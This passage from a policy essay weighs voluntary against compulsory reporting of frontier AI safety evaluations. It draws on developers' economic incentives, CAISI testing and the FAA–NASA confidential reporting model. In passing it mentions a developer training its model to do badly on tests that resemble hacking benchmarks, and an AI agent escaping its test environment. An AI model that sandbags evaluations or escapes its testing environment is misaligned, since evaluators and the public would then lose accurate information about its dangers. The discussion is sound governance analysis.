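A hospital needs instructions rather than a technical assessment, as defenders of private channels can point out. But somebody has to realise that the finding concerns hospitals and then write the instructions. This takes staff, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that Executive Order 14409 relied on existing funds. The Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. If an agency has to take people off other work to pass on warnings, it will pass on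 fewer.

### A developer told of a serious problem changes its plans

CAISI found a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. A developer may also act because it fears a lawsuit. Once an agency has described a danger in writing, the developer can't easily tell a court that it didn't know. Even an agency with no power to give orders can therefore make it riskier for a developer to do nothing.

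The premise is weakest when the company would bear the cost of a delay and other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $200 million, while an immediate release has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so society is better off with the delay. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, its expected cost is $100 million, and it is financially better off releasing the model immediately.

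Competition makes this worse. A developer may believe that a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, and so that even a long delay would protect the public for only a month. Two careful developers could then both release early because each expected the other to.

Some executives care about the harm for its own sake and would accept the financial loss, but then whether the premise holds depends on who runs the company. Officials can also press a reluctant developer to wait. If it waits because it fears an export order, the public is protected, but that protection comes partly from the threat of compulsion and not from voluntary sharing alone.

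### How the premises combine

Suppose that the premises hold with chances of 90%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have held. These numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate them. The chance that the whole chain holds is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.28

Each premise is fairly likely to hold, but the chance that all of them hold is only about 28%. Even if each premise had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only 59%.

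Each chance needs to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. Suppose half of all developers satisfied all five premises and the other half satisfied none. Each premise alone would hold half the time, and multiplying the five halves gives about 3%. But the whole chain would hold 50% of the time, because any developer that satisfied the first premise would satisfy the rest. Real developers probably fall between this case and one where the premises are independent. A developer that reports bad news candidly is also more likely to act on it, so a critic who estimates each premise separately and multiplies the estimates will be too pessimistic.

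The calculation can also illustrate what different reforms could do. The second and fourth premises depend mainly on the agencies. If they checked everything perfectly and always told the right people, the invented figure would rise from 28% to 44%. The other three depend mainly on the developer. If a law made those three certain but left the agencies as they were, the figure would be 64%. The invented numbers can't show which reform is better, but neither would be enough alone, because a law on developers wouldn't make up for an understaffed evaluator, and a developer could still refuse to delay a launch after a better evaluation.

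If one of the premises fails, disaster may still be avoided, because the developer may discover the danger itself or nobody may exploit it. Information can also be useful even if the developer ignores it. If CISA only wants to warn hospitals before a release, the fifth premise is unnecessary, and the remaining premises all hold about 40% of the time, using the same numbers. Voluntary sharing is therefore better at preparing defenders than at stopping a dangerous release.

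### The case against compulsion

The best argument against a legal duty to report is that it could make developers less candid. A company that must report will be tempted to report only what the law requires, in words its lawyers have chosen. It may also search less thoroughly for problems. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose results leads companies to collect fewer of them. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI developer could similarly avoid testing whether its model can attack hospitals.

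Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the test as well as the result, but someone would have to specify the test. A statute that named the best hacking benchmark of 2026 could be out of date within a year. Congress could let an agency choose and update the tests, as it often does with technical rules, but that can be slow, as the delays to CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents show. CAISI and a developer can change a voluntary test as soon as both agree.

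A compulsory test can also distort what it measures. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that published report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A developer whose launch depended on a hacking score might train its model to do badly on tasks that resembled the test, without making it less useful to attackers.

Companies also have reason to worry about their secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects that, even under the voluntary framework, agencies could ask more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards. A developer that distrusts an agency's security can currently refuse to answer, but a law might require it to hand over the information. A penalty for leaking wouldn't help the developer much after a competitor had read that information.

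### The case for compulsion

Supporters of a law can point out that voluntary sharing leaves out developers who decline to take part. If the economists' reasoning is even partly right, developers with worrying results have the most reason to decline. A law would cover them too, though it couldn't easily reach a foreign company that released its model abroad.

A law would also last longer than an official's policy or a CEO's promise. President Trump's June 2026 order includes some tasks similar to those in the Biden order he had rescinded, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later president could rescind Trump's order just as quickly, and a new owner could end a company's cooperation. Repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature.

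Finally, a law could give officials clearer power to stop a release than the export rules they used against Anthropic in June. It could also make rivals wait under the same conditions, so a developer would lose less business by being careful.

Many of the objections are to a long, detailed law. A short one could require a minimum testing period and a complete list of test results, and let officials delay a release for a few weeks on stated grounds. CAISI and the developers could settle the technical details by agreement. This approach would answer the objection about speed fairly well. The objection about candour is harder to answer. Engineers would know that anything they told the evaluator might delay their own product, and aviation has faced the same problem for half a century.

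### Confidential reporting in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, but it also wants them to report their mistakes. In 1975 it started a voluntary reporting programme and soon decided that people would report more if someone else received the reports. It gave the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

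FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the arrangement. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form to the sender, who can keep it as proof of having reported. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. NASA quickly passes on warnings of urgent dangers, without the names, and regularly publishes findings.

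People who report to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* get some protection from penalties. The FAA may still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976.

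This voluntary system depends on the regulator's binding powers, because the promise to waive a fine matters only if the FAA can impose one. Pilots also still have to make any other reports that the rules require. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a control incident gains nothing from a similar promise. A law could therefore make voluntary reporting more attractive, provided it kept the confidential channel separate from enforcement.

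*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests that policymakers have many such combinations to choose from. It examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the recipient of the reports, their anonymity and their enforcement as separate choices. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the FAA's system and probably run by NIST. Like NASA, NIST has no power to punish developers, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order against Anthropic.

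Reports don't guarantee action, even when a powerful regulator receives them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had failed to act in time on data about earlier close encounters and on warnings from local controllers.

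Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one airline reporting programme held 85 pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. An automated system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, partly because they were looking mainly for broken rules rather than danger. The army didn't take part in the main data-sharing programme, and the airline couldn't see some of the most useful data.

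A witness also told the board that managers had often discouraged reports because reporting made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Aviation had a confidential channel, automatically collected data and a regulator that could close the helicopter route, but the information still didn't lead to a decision. An AI reporting law could fail the same way if nobody had the job of looking for patterns and acting on them.

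AI differs from aviation in two ways that weaken the comparison. NASA can protect a pilot's identity because there are so many pilots and airlines. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 262 operators in a single scheme. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report that a new model had broken into a software company would probably identify the model's developer even if it didn't name them. The second difference is that the FAA's leniency is for inadvertent mistakes, whereas a company that releases a model with a known weakness has made a deliberate choice.

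Other people can usually see part of what happens in the air, but an AI developer may have the only record of what its model did in a test. If an aircraft flies too low, for example, radar records it, and controllers and other pilots may notice. Aviation also changes slowly enough that a pattern in five years of reports is still useful, while a developer may replace a model several times in those years. Lessons about how people set up tests will probably last longer than lessons about a particular model.

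Public lessons are harder to produce for the same reasons. A private pilot argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that confidential AI reporting will succeed only if the public learns from it. NASA can publish a useful account of a misunderstood radio call without identifying the pilot. An equally detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment might identify the company and show others how to repeat the escape.

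Reports from individual employees would be closer to the aviation model than reports from companies would be. A large developer may have hundreds of engineers who know about a failed test, so a confidential channel could protect one of them fairly well, even if everyone could guess the company. It could also reveal results the company had decided not to share. The engineer would need protection from the employer as well as the government, and a promise of confidentiality like NASA's can't protect them from a manager who works out who sent the report.
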